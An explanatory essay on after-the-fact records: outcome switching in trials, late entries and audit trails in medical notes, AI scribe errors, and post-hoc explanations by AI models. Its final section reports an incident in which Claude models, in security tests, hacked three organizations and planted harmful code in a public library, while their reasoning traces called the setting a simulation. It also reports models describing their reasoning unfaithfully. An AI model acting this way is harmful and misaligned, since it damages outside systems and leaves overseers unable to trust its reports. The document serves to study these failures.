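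COMPare did not examine whether switching outcomes made treatments look better, but Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that found eight studies of this question. In those studies, switching favored significant results in about half of the trials, though missing data probably hid other cases.

The TARG Meta-Research Group combined 89 audits, nearly all of medical studies, and estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies differed from their registration or protocol on at least one primary outcome. Many of the audits did not record whether the paper had disclosed the change, so the estimate includes some legitimate changes.

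### Late plans and vague plans

A registration date is useful only if it comes before the results. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* examined five psychiatry journals that required researchers to register trials before starting them. Of the 181 published trials covered by the rule, 21 had no registration. Researchers registered 61 of the other 160 after the trial began, including 30 that were at least a year late.

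Late registration does not prove that anyone had looked at the results, since in many trials the researchers don't learn who received the treatment until the end. Psychology experiments are easier to abuse, because a researcher can run one in a week, study the data, and then file a plan that predicts them. The registry shows when the plan was filed, but not what the researcher already knew. Registered reports make writing the plan afterwards riskier, because reviewers may ask for design changes that don't match the existing data.

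Vagueness is probably a more common problem than deceit. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared the plans for 300 psychology studies with the resulting papers. The plans often lacked details another researcher would need to carry out the study, and researchers often departed from them without saying so in the paper. Most departures concerned how they collected data, which statistical model they used and whom they excluded. Plans written with a detailed template were usually more useful.

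A plan to exclude inattentive participants is almost impossible to break if it doesn't specify how to identify them. Researchers can decide what it means after seeing the data and still say they followed it. General Electric's accountants, by contrast, had fixed limits and had to reinterpret them once they knew what those limits would cost.

### A plan does not make a theory good

Even a precise plan, filed on time and followed exactly, can describe a poor test. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue that a statistical test tells us about a theory only as far as the statistical model represents that theory. Suppose psychologists test whether loneliness harms memory by comparing word recall in people who live alone and people who live with others. They could fix every detail beforehand and still learn little about loneliness, because many people who live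 alone are not lonely. Szollosi and colleagues also doubt that writing a plan will lead researchers to better theories.

Defenders can accept most of this. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* makes the narrower claim that preregistration shows readers what the researchers planned and what they did not. The psychologist Lakens (2025), in his lecture slides, describes most criticism of preregistration, in another psychologist's words, as "half-baked" and long since answered. That seems too dismissive of the point about theories, which preregistration does not address because it was never meant to.

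Others doubt that the order of hypothesis and result matters so much. *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) argues that the supposed harms are misconceived or lack evidence, and Kerr conceded that it was an open question whether the harms exceeded the benefits. A famous example from physics supports the doubters. Einstein's theory of general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and physicists still count this as strong support for the theory. But Einstein had almost nothing he could adjust to make the theory fit. When a psychologist has a dozen measures and a flexible theory, readers need the preregistered plan to see how much was adjusted.

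The defenders also lost a prominent piece of evidence. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new findings in social and behavioral science could replicate at a high rate, meaning other teams could repeat the studies and get similar results. They credited rigorous practices, including preregistration. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes preregistration and whose executive director co-wrote the paper, publicized it in a post called *The reforms are working*.

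The journal retracted the paper in 2024. According to the retraction notice, the paper misstated what the project had set out to test, outcomes were selected "with knowledge of the data", and the measures and analyses behind the main claim were not preregistered. The paper had said that these analyses were preregistered. Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, writes in the blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that she looked for the pilot studies' preregistrations and found only a handful.

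Critics could establish all this because the project's files were public. As in the census case, documents from the time showed that a later account was inaccurate, though it took outsiders months to establish this. Two peer reviewers had already complained about the missing detail on the pilot studies. The statistician Andrew Gelman, commenting on the post, said that huge numbers of published papers have similar faults and that the journal had held this one to a higher standard. He thought that preregistration can improve good science but cannot make bad science good.

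The retraction removes evidence that preregistration raises replication rates, but it does not show that preregistration fails to raise them. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated tests of 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, and 151 (55%) held up. This gives later research a baseline, but that project did not set out to test preregistration either.

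### Saying what changed

Plans would be unworkable if researchers could never depart from them, so researchers can usually run any analysis they like as long as they label it. They report the planned tests as confirmatory and anything they thought of after seeing the data as exploratory. If patients under 60 seem to do better, for example, the researchers can say so, and another study can test it properly.

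Researchers can treat changes to the plan in the same way, by listing each planned step they changed, what they did instead and why. Some changes are harmless, such as replacing a broken instrument before anyone has seen the results. Others make it much easier for a false hypothesis to appear supported, such as moving the main measurement from 12 months to 3 after learning that the benefit fades. Readers can tell the two kinds apart only if the researchers disclose what they knew when they made the change. The PCAOB's rule on late additions to auditors' files relies on the same idea.

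COMPare followed this practice itself. The team added two outcomes at the end of the project and said they were unplanned. It also published its data as it went along, which allowed others to find two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded, and the team admitted both.

Disclosure depends on the researchers, who may not notice that they have departed from a plan they wrote years earlier. Peer reviewers seldom notice either. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* (Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud, 2013) surveyed 676 people who had recently reviewed a clinical trial and found that only about a third had looked at its registration. Reviewers who did find a discrepancy nearly always mentioned it.

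Making registrations easier to find may not be enough. The TARG Meta-Research Group mentions a trial in which sending reviewers information about the registration had no detectable effect on discrepancies. *Discrepancy review* (2022) describes a more direct method, in which journals added a reviewer whose only task was to compare the manuscript with the registration. Authors addressed most of these reviewers' comments. The project covered just 21 manuscripts and tested whether the method was practical, so it could not show whether papers became more accurate.

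### Leaving the comparison to software

Language models could make these checks cheap enough to be routine. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that compares a registration with a paper. The user uploads both and chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome. The software finds the most relevant passages in each document, and a language model summarizes them and judges whether they differ. The user sees the passages next to the judgment and can overrule it. A report costs about 40 cents to produce and takes one to ten minutes. One of the developers, Malte Elson, was among the reviewers who questioned the retracted paper before it was published.

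RegCheck's developers had not finished measuring its accuracy when they described it in January 2026. They said it often caught changes that their own team had missed, but could also overlook real deviations and report false ones, and they advised users to verify everything. Measuring accuracy is hard because experts disagree about what counts as a deviation. The developers therefore plan to test whether RegCheck agrees with human checkers as often as the checkers agree with one another, and to try it on artificial papers with planted discrepancies. A more cautious tool from Scienceverse retrieves the planned sample size from a preregistration and leaves the comparison to the user.

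Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues used a large language model to look for changes to the registered outcomes of 27,227 drug trials, too many to check by hand. They presented the study, *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, at a 2025 conference on peer review. In 40.7% of the trials, researchers had meaningfully changed a primary outcome in the registry after the trial started. The rate was 48% for industry-funded trials and 33% for the rest, and changes became less common over time.

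Anyone can see these changes in the registry's history, and the researchers may have made many of them for good reasons before seeing any data. The total is also uncertain, because on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.88 at detecting added outcomes but only 0.67 at detecting modified ones, which were the most common kind. The model compared versions of the registry entry, so its results don't show whether the published papers mentioned the changes.

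Papers can also misdescribe the analysis the researchers ran. The Bennett Institute (2026) at the University of Oxford described a prototype called CodeBot that compares a paper with the computer code behind its results. It looks for discrepancies, such as a factor that the code adjusts for but the paper never mentions, and the institute reports that it detected them well in a set of health studies with public code. Checking the code gives better evidence of what the researchers did than comparing two descriptions of it. But the check covers only the code they chose to publish, which may leave out analyses they tried and deleted.

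## Clinical documentation: notes made during care, and what they miss

Scientists can file a plan before they run an experiment, but doctors and nurses often have to act first and write the note later. The rules for medical notes therefore allow some delay and focus on making late changes visible. They work fairly well for catching someone who rewrites a note after a patient has died, but do much less about notes that staff write promptly but get wrong.

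### Adding to a note without disguising it

Doctors in the UK must keep "clear, accurate, contemporaneous and legible" records. The General Medical Council's *Annex*, a set of extracts from its standards for doctors, counts a record as contemporaneous if the doctor makes it at the time of the events or as soon as possible afterwards. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, expects doctors to document a service when they provide it, according to *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), instructions from the Medicare agency, CMS, to the contractors who check claims.

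American guidance distinguishes two kinds of addition to a medical record. According to ICD10monitor's *Making Late Entries, Addendums, and Corrections to the Medical Record*, a late entry supplies something the writer left out of the original note, while an addendum supplies information that was not available at the time. A doctor who examines a patient's calf on Monday but records it on Tuesday is making a late entry. If a blood result arrives on Tuesday, she records it in an addendum. The difference matters to a reviewer because a late entry, unlike most addendums, depends on the doctor's memory. *Addendum Reference*, from the Medicare contractor Noridian, says that an addendum must not alter or delete anything already in the record.

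A doctor correcting a mistake in paper notes should cross it out with a thin line that leaves the original readable, then add the date, her initials and the reason. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against complaints, says this prevents anyone from accusing the doctor of passing off the new version as written at the time. *Can I amend patient records if key information is missing?*, from the MDU, another defense organization, describes a doctor who had left something out of her notes and still had room for it in the right section. Her adviser told her she could add it as long as it was clear when she had done so.

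Medicare has become more lenient about doctors who don't clearly mark changes to their notes. Under the older rules, set out by CGS Medicare (2016), reviewers had to ignore unmarked changes, such as an undated comment in a margin, even if the doctor lost the payment as a result. CMS, which runs Medicare, still tells doctors to mark changes clearly, but since June 2024 it has told reviewers not to refuse a claim merely because a doctor failed to do so. It remains strict when something had to be done by a certain time. If a doctor had to sign a treatment plan before therapy began, she can't fix a missing signature with a statement signed afterwards.

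Clinical trials have a stricter standard because regulators use the data to decide whether to approve a drug. Data must be attributable to a known person, legible, contemporaneous (recorded at the time), original and accurate, which researchers abbreviate to ALCOA. The current international standard, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), adds "complete" to the list. It took effect in the EU in July 2025.

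Under this guideline, researchers must decide before the trial which documents count as the original records, so they can't choose among versions later. They may not disable the audit trail, and its timestamps must be unambiguous. Anyone who corrects an error that could affect the results must justify the correction with records from around the time of the original entry. A doctor's recollection alone would not be enough, just as an auditor's spoken explanation alone is not enough to prove that the audit team did its work.

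### Who opened the record, and when

In most hospitals, the electronic record system keeps an audit trail that doctors and nurses don't normally see. According to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, it logs who entered the system, when and from where, and what they viewed, wrote, changed or printed. An investigator can therefore check whether a doctor opened a colleague's warning immediately or hours later.

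The hospital that holds the audit trail is often the defendant. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a man had lost his leg below the knee after foot surgery in New York, and his lawyers wanted the audit trail for the 17 days from the operation. The hospital first gave them an incomplete file, then produced more than 1,400 pages and argued that the trail would only duplicate them. New York's Appellate Division ordered the hospital to hand over the trail. The judges noted, in a passage quoted by the Journal of AHIMA, that the law requires hospitals to keep audit trails and that this one was relevant to when the patient received care.

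A 2025 New York ruling held that a patient who wants the audit trail early in a case must first show good reason to doubt the record, such as missing pages. In *Harms v Lewis* (2026), a widow lost her first attempt to obtain audit trails after hospital representatives swore that they were no longer available. When her lawyers questioned the representatives in person, their answers contradicted the sworn statements and suggested that some of the data might still exist. The Appellate Division then upheld an order for disclosure. Requiring a good reason for doubt protects hospitals from speculative requests, but a skillful alteration leaves no missing pages, so the patients who most need the trail may have little evidence to justify requesting it.

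Audit trails are also hard to interpret. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* describes an attempt to determine which messages were in doctors' inboxes when an alert arrived. The logs kept no snapshots of the inboxes, so the researchers had to collect a year of earlier messages and work out which ones the doctor had not yet dealt with. Even a perfect log would show only that a doctor opened a page, not whether she read it.

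### A note amended after a death

Suppose a man is recovering from bowel surgery. At 4 p.m. a doctor writes: "Some abdominal pain. Stable. Continue." He collapses overnight and dies at 3:10 a.m. from a leak where the surgeon had joined the bowel. At 3:50 a.m. the doctor adds to the 4 p.m. note: "Abdomen soft. Considered leak, unlikely as pulse normal. Asked nurses to call if pulse over 100."

The doctor could have written the same note for innocent or suspect reasons. He may have done all of this at 4 p.m., had to leave for another patient, and now be recording details that the family and the hospital will need. Or he may know what killed the man and what investigators will ask, and be writing the note to answer them. Even then, he may believe what he writes, since hindsight bias could lead him to remember a passing thought as a considered judgment.

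The audit trail proves when the doctor wrote the addition. It might also show that he opened the nurses' chart at 3:45, in which case "pulse normal" could have come from the chart rather than his memory. A monitor may have stored the 4 p.m. pulse, and a nurse may have written down the instruction to call, which would let a reviewer check those details. But considering a leak and dismissing it would have left no trace, so the reviewer could verify nearly everything in the addition except the doctor's reasoning.

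Labeling a late addition to a patient's chart can matter a great deal in court. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* (Ghaith, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes *Buchanan v Metrolina Medical Associates*, in which an emergency patient had developed chest pressure and breathlessness during a long journey. The doctor sent the patient home with an antibiotic, and the patient died the next day of a blood clot in the lungs. Data from the record system showed that after the death the doctor had added to the chart that he had examined the patient's calf, where such clots often form, and that the patient had refused a heart tracing. Ghaith and colleagues accept that these additions may have been true, but they looked like a cover-up, and the doctor settled for $3 million. If he had labeled them as late entries, it would still be uncertain whether they were true, but he would not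 have misled anyone about when he wrote them.

In another case, a doctor altered an infant's chart to hide a fever, and the court awarded $20 million. Ghaith and colleagues chose their cases from a legal database to teach doctors about documentation, so the collection can't show how often doctors alter records or how often they get away with it.

### Prompt and wrong

Checking whether ordinary notes are true requires someone to watch the care. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues had trained observers follow nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient visits at two hospitals. The observers made audio recordings and marked down each physical examination as it happened. The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time. Three others withdrew after learning its real purpose.

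The doctors typically wrote in their notes that they had asked about symptoms in 14 body systems, such as the heart or the skin, while the recordings supported five. The researchers could confirm 38.5% of these entries. Much of the gap came from a stock phrase stating that all other systems were negative, which doctors used in more than half of the notes. Without that phrase, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%. For physical examinations that an observer could have seen, such as listening to the lungs, the researchers could confirm 53.2% of entries.

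The errors were far from random. This table gives the share of recorded examinations that the observers could not confirm:

| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or breathlessness | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal, urinary or genital problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

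When a patient came in with stomach pain, the doctor had nearly always examined the abdomen as recorded, but usually had not done the ear or throat examinations that the note also recorded. The part of the note that explained the decision was therefore fairly reliable, but the rest was not. Berdahl and colleagues suspected that text filled in automatically by the software was a cause, and pointed out that Medicare has tied payment to documentation since 1995. Nine trainees from one program can't represent all doctors, and they might have taken some of the recorded symptoms from a nurse's notes. The notes were signed on time and had nothing suspicious about their dates, so an audit trail would not have revealed these inaccuracies.

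A doctor who copies yesterday's examination into today's note gives an old observation a new date. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* lists this among the known risks of existing notes, because an error can spread from one visit to the next. Templates can also add false statements. Ghaith and colleagues give the example of a standard phrase saying that a patient moves all four limbs, in the chart of someone who has had an amputation.

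Anesthesia allows another kind of check, because a machine can measure blood pressure while a person writes it down. Reich, Wood and colleagues (2000), in *Arterial blood pressure and heart rate discrepancies*, compared 81 pairs of handwritten and computer-generated records of brain and nerve operations. The handwritten records had lower peaks and higher troughs in blood pressure, and fewer extreme values. This suggests that anesthetists recorded blood pressure as steadier than it was, whether because they rounded wishfully or because they filled in the chart after a busy spell.

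Tomlinson, Pimentel and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothing Effect in Vital Sign Recordings*, doubted this. They noted that Reich's pairs came from different patients, and that staff in other studies might have ignored false readings from a loose sensor, or missed brief extremes because they wrote readings down less often. In their own data, from 271 patients recovering from surgery, staff did not make heart or breathing rates look more normal. They did make blood oxygen look slightly more normal, by about 0.9 percentage points when the level was 91%. Handwritten heart rates often differed from the monitor's by ten beats a minute or more, but in either direction. However, these were ward staff making routine checks, whereas an anesthetist's chart is also a record of how well the anesthetist did.

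Electronic records are usually more complete than handwritten ones. Edwards, Hagen and colleagues (2013) found this with a 32-item checklist in *A randomized comparison between records made with an anesthesia information management system*. They also confirmed that being watched can change how anesthetists keep records, which is why Berdahl's team hid the purpose of its study. *The effect of Anesthesia Information Management Systems (AIMS) on perioperative epidural documentation* compared 100 electronic records with 97 handwritten ones. The electronic records were better on 11 of 15 items and worse on one. But a form that prompts for every item also makes it easy to fill in an item nobody checked, as the emergency doctors' notes showed.

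### Writing for the next nurse or for a jury

Ghaith and colleagues report that documentation plays a part in 10% to 20% of malpractice suits, and that lawyers often decide from the notes whether to take a case. Doctors therefore have a reason to record whatever would look good in court. In one New York case, a patient with a headache died of a brain hemorrhage. A trainee said that a neurologist had advised against further tests, but the neurologist remembered no such conversation and nobody had written it down. The jury awarded $44 million.

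Standard forms protect doctors less than they may expect. A Florida patient with a severe headache signed a form accepting the risks of leaving before doctors had finished their tests, and died of a ruptured aneurysm days later. Despite the form, the court was not convinced that anyone had really explained the danger or tried to persuade him to stay, and the verdict was $9 million. A few sentences recording what the doctor said to him would have been better evidence, though they would have taken longer to write.

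The main drawback of recording fuller reasons is the time it takes. *Beyond Time Saved* cites an estimate that doctors spend about two hours on electronic records for every hour with patients. Requiring full reasons for every clinical decision would add to that time, and tired doctors would probably respond by using more stock phrases.

Defenders of detailed notes reply that the notes are primarily for the patient's later care. MDU's *Effective record keeping* lists the purposes of notes, with reminding the doctor and informing colleagues ahead of providing evidence. In one case in Ghaith's collection, a patient died after a transcription service changed 8 units of insulin to 80 in a discharge summary. This is a good reason to record doses accurately and explain clearly why the doctor chose a treatment, since a colleague on the night shift may have to decide whether to continue it. It doesn't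 justify listing 14 normal body systems, which makes the useful information harder to find.

### A draft from a recording

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, which records and transcribes the visit and drafts a note for the doctor to edit and sign. The time savings have been modest. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual methods. Across about 72,000 visits, doctors using one of the scribes, Nabla, spent nearly 10% less time on notes than the control group, according to the trade magazine 24x7. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* notes that the trial was short and took place at a single academic center. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a similar result from a non-randomized comparison of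 more than 1,800 users and 6,770 controls. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, reports on a study in which doctors saved a little time but their notes got longer.

Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, points out that both scribes in the randomized trial still made clinically significant errors. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a much smaller comparison, in which reviewers scored 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher overall (37.1 out of 40 against 34.6), mainly because they were more thorough and better organized, but slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 out of 5 against 4.83).

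Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed error count in *One note in three*. They ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some real and some scripted, and examined 565 notes. Between 28% and 97% of the notes contained a verified failure, depending on how strict the standard was. An independent clinician checked 12 of the findings and agreed with all of them. In one consultation, the doctor explicitly took back a treatment, and two of the scribes recorded it as given. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), reports that two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The emergency doctors had also recorded examinations that apparently never happened, but they knew whether they had done them.

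A doctor can delete an invented examination if she notices it, but omissions are harder to catch and may be more common. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 AI-written sentences in which 3.45% involved omissions and 1.47% involved invented content. To spot an omission, the doctor has to reconstruct the visit from memory, which is much of the work the scribe was supposed to save. Other AI models are little help, since those tested in the companion paper did hardly better than chance when asked whether anything was missing from a note.

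Some errors in an AI scribe's notes come from an interpreter. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers staged visits containing 20 interpreter mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes, and another repeated 12. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would have no way to notice these mistakes.

*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch, the patient watchdog in England, found that AI scribes had recorded wrong drugs and diagnoses. Twenty-seven such tools were in use and none was regulated as a medical device, so the main check is the doctor who signs the notes.

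### Whose reasons are they?

CMS treats a doctor's signature as confirmation that a note adequately documents the care, and does not require a human scribe to sign. If the same approach applies to software that writes notes, the doctor who signs is responsible for the note, as an agency head is for a signed explanation that staff wrote. But the signature doesn't show that the reasons in the note are the ones the doctor had.

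*For the record* observes that a scribe needs judgment to decide what is clinically relevant and what the note can safely omit. The recording contains only what people said, and doctors often keep their reasoning to themselves. Suppose a doctor hears a patient's cough, remembers that the patient recently had chemotherapy, and says only, "I'll give you an antibiotic, just to be safe." The scribe writes: "Antibiotic for suspected bacterial chest infection." The doctor reads this ten minutes later, finds it reasonable and signs. Two days later a colleague sees a clear chest X-ray and stops the antibiotic, not knowing that the first doctor was worried about the patient's weak immune system.

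The doctor in this example has approved a rationalization that she didn't write. It is harder to catch than an invented examination because it is plausible and contradicts nothing in the recording. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that she may also later remember the scribe's reason as her own. The trials of scribes measured time, burnout and the quality of notes, so they don't show how often either happens. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* reports that clinicians at two American hospital systems worried that AI notes could lose signs of uncertainty, and uncertainty was the doctor's main reason here.

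Scribe software can also preserve reasons that would otherwise be lost. A doctor may explain her thinking aloud to the patient but leave it out when she types the note at the end of the day. The software's recording keeps it in her own words. If the hospital keeps the recording, the draft and the doctor's edits, a reviewer can tell which reasons she spoke, which she typed, and which the software drafted and she left unchanged.

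## Explanations an AI system gives after it has acted

A doctor who signs a note drafted by software can at least compare it with what she was thinking. When a bank's scoring program refuses a loan, no person reasoned through the decision, so the bank has to produce a reason afterwards if the applicant asks why. It can run a separate tool that tests how the program's output depends on its inputs. If the program is a language model, the bank can also ask the model, which will write a fluent answer.

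*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on what happens inside AI models, mentions MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that was built from explicit rules and had its own system for explaining its decisions. Such a program can display the rule it applied. A language model has no such rule to display, so its explanation is a new piece of writing that may have little to do with how it reached its answer. A separate tool computes something definite about the model, but somebody has to choose what it computes.

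### Two reasons for one refusal

Suppose a bank scores applicants by subtracting twice their debt from their income, both in thousands of euros, and lends to anyone who scores at least 20. Maria earns 28,000 and owes 9,000. She scores 28 − 18 = 10, and the bank refuses her.

Feature attribution divides an outcome among the program's inputs, or features. One common method compares the applicant with a reference group. The bank's average applicant earns 40,000, owes 8,000 and scores 24, which is 14 points more than Maria. Her lower income accounts for 12 of those points and her higher debt for 2, so the bank can tell her that her income was the main reason.

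A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Maria would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more or owed €5,000 less. A tool that looks for the smallest change in euros will give her debt as the reason. Changing the reference group can also single out her debt. People in Maria's job earn €28,000 and owe €4,000 on average, and compared with them, she falls short only on debt.

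| How the bank explains the refusal | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Compared with the average applicant | Income (12 of 14 points) |
| Compared with people in the same job | Debt (all 10 points) |
| Smallest change that would reverse it | Debt (5,000 less) |

All three explanations are true, and Maria could check them if she knew the formula. Real scoring programs have dozens of inputs that affect one another, which makes the disagreements worse. Suppose a different bank refuses anyone who earns under 30,000 or has missed a payment, and Maria fails both tests. A tool that changes one input at a time would report that neither mattered, because she would still be refused if only one were fixed. SHAP, a popular attribution tool, would attribute the refusal equally to both. In its simplest form, it starts with a typical applicant, whom the bank accepts, and substitutes Maria's details one by one.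 Whichever detail goes in first causes the refusal and the second changes nothing, so averaging over both orders attributes half the refusal to each.

### When the bank expects a lawsuit

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the freedom to choose among several explanations is harmless or even useful when everyone wants the same thing. A developer looking for a fault in her own program, for example, can learn from several explanations. But a bank that expects an applicant to sue for discrimination would rather give the explanation that is hardest to contest.

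The experiments show how much choice a bank has over the explanations it gives. When four tools explained the same prediction about a person's income, one gave great weight to the first of 12 inputs, while another gave the most weight to the ninth. On a standard set of German credit data, an ordinary scoring program had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. The bank also chooses the program. Two programs that agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes could give different explanations even where they agreed, so a bank could pick the one whose explanations were more convenient. In the most worrying example, SHAP's explanations for a cancer-prediction program that was 96% accurate were hard to tell from its explanations for the same program trained on random answers.

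Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated program has no single true reason for a decision. The bank is therefore better placed than the lawyer who tries ten arguments in private, because all of its candidate explanations may be accurate. The main danger is that the bank leaves out the explanation that would reveal discrimination. An outside examiner could check the explanations by running the program on her own cases. But Bordt and colleagues say that once she can do that, she should ignore the explanations and test the program for discrimination directly.

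Counterfactual explanations are still useful as advice to Maria, who is not an examiner and can't run the program. If the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with 5,000 less debt, she knows what to change, and she can hold the bank to that statement if she repays the money and it refuses her again. But the explanation does little to help detect discrimination, because advice about her debt can be sound even if the program also penalizes women.

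Another reply is that a regulator could choose the tool, its settings and the reference group before the bank decides any cases, much as accounting rules require a company to name its hedge at the start. The bank would then have much less choice, though it could still pick among equally accurate programs. Bordt and colleagues suggest that if the law requires real explanations, banks may have to use programs simple enough to read, but they knew of no research on how well such programs work when the parties are opponents. Maria's first bank could still choose which reason to tell her, but if it published its formula, she could work out the others.

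Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, worry that explanations may shift blame away from the people responsible for an algorithm. Telling Maria to owe less suggests that she controlled the result, and draws attention away from whoever decided that debt should count double. They also suggest that people may blame a program that appears to give reasons, instead of its developers. They cite studies in which people blamed AI systems for harm about as much as they blamed humans, but these studies do not establish how much an explanation adds to that blame.

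### How a model describes its arithmetic

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out that the last digit must be 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had done this, the model instead described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

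Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain their choices by what would plausibly have caused them. Checking the sum would not reveal the mismatch, since the method the model describes and the one it uses both give 95. The mismatch would matter for predicting the model's mistakes, because forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, while an error in estimating the size of the sum could give 105.

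This finding comes from one small model doing one simple task, and tracing tools reveal only part of a computation. It shows that an explanation can be wrong about the process even when the answer is right and the model has nothing to gain, but not how often this happens.

### Explanations that help predict behavior

A more practical test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked models to make a judgment, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain it. A second model then saw a slightly different patient and predicted the first model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

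gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improved from 70% correct to 79%, for example, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including the leading ones of late 2025, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. To test whether any plausible explanation would help as much, they substituted one from a model in a different product line that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. About nine-tenths of the benefit could therefore have come from an outsider who had seen only the question and the answer.

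For 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predicting models got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Someone who read only the first answer would have thought the principle was the reason for the choice.

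The average gain was 43% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas. The models also had no obvious reason to conceal anything. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold if the models had such a reason, which is when an overseer would most want their explanations to be reliable.

Researchers still disagree about whether models know anything about themselves that an outsider could not work out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed. In one study, a model trained to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model given the same information. In another, models' opinions on whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models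 needed fewer examples to learn to explain themselves than to learn to explain other models, which suggests that training can improve self-reports.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are skeptical that models can observe their own internal states. Anthropic researchers had altered the internal state of Claude models while they ran, and the models could sometimes tell. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on four other models and added trials in which they changed only the prompt, to push the model toward a particular idea. The models often reported that someone had altered their internal state in those trials too. The models may have detected that something was odd without knowing what. The original Claude models might have done better, but outsiders could not run the experiment on them.

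Singh and colleagues set a demanding standard that requires a model to monitor its own states, not merely be affected by them. Mayne's results show that an explanation can help an overseer without meeting this standard. A more ordinary difficulty is that a model can give different answers and explanations each time someone asks the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single explanation is therefore never definitive evidence, and adds that asking for one can make a model's answers worse.

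### What Claude wrote, did and said later

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic thought at first that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model misbehavior, because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning traces.

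In September, Anthropic withdrew that account. It wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude said it believed. Its new assessment drew on several kinds of evidence, which did not agree.

The logs showed what the models had done. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful code in a public software library, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used access details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. But the logs could not show whether the model believed any of this was real.

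In its reasoning traces, Mythos 5 described what it was seeing as part of a simulation for 72% of its actions, and it clearly called the evidence real only three times. In one of those cases it wrote that an obstacle "smells like the REAL internet", then talked itself out of this at the next step. Anthropic then showed each piece of evidence to other copies of the model, without the history of the incident, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could evidently recognize the signs of a real system, so its traces were a poor guide to what the evidence showed. They were still useful, because without them nobody could have discovered the mismatch.

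Investigators can question an AI model without the hindsight an official would have, because they can cut off the record at any moment and question a copy that has seen nothing later. When the record was cut off soon after Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the code, as many as 88% of the answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world, but almost none did by the time it published the code.

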